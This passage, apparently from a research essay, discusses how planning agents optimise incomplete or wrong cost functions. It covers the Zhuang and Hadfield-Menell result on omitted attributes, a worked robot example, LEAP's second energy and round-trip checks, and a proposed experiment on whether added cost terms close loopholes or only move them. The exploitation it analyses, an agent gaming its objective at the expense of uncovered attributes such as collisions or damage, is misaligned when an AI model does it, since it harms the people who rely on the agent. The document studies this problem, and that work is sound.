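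The second reply is the strongest for narrow tasks, but a more capable planner will tend to find ways to separate attributes that used to go together. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The agent can leave the omitted attributes unchanged, which requires it to keep track of them, or people can keep revising the objective as the agent works. Revising the objective is hard to reconcile with LeCun's rule that nobody may modify the intrinsic cost.

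### Do more terms close loopholes or move them?

The theorem is discouraging for incomplete costs because it applies even if the objective omits only one attribute, but omitting fewer attributes can still reduce the loss. For example, the robot could have a third attribute, tidiness c, with the same 10 units to share, the same minimum and utility log a + log b + log c. An objective that counts only speed then leads to a utility of −6.9, while one that counts speed and care leads to −1.4. The highest possible utility is 3.6, so including care recovers a good part of the loss even though tidiness stays at its minimum.

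For wrong costs, the benefit of a second energy depends on whether both energies misjudge the same plans. If each misjudges one plan in 10,000 independently, both misjudge only one plan in 100 million, and a search over 100,000 plans has a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan. If both rely on the same false prediction, the second adds no protection. The round-trip check has an advantage over LEAP's second energy because it compares the prediction with the planned actions, which are known exactly.

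New terms can also interfere with each other, partly because of their relative scales. Dai and Du list relative scale among the conditions for combining energies successfully. With λ at 1 or 3 instead of 10, LEAP's average success rate was 88.5% or 89.0% respectively, lower than without the second energy. Adding a third energy, which penalised movement near the end of the plan, lowered LEAP's success rate from 96.5% to 94.0%.

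An experiment could test whether adding terms to a cost closes a loophole or only moves it. Researchers would add the terms one at a time, using the same frozen world model throughout. For each version of the cost, they would search with budgets from ten iterations to many thousands and execute the plan after every iteration. They would record the predicted cost, the achieved cost, task success and several attributes that no term covers, such as collisions or damage to other objects. If the terms close the loophole, success should level off and stay level at any budget, without the uncovered attributes getting worse. If they only move it, success should still peak and decline, but later, or the damage should shift to whatever the cost still omits.

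Tian and colleagues have run a small part of this experiment by doubling the search from 30 to 60 iterations with the round-trip check in place. Success rose from 79% to 82% on Cube, changed by only one percentage point on TwoRoom, and fell from 76% to 65% on Wall.
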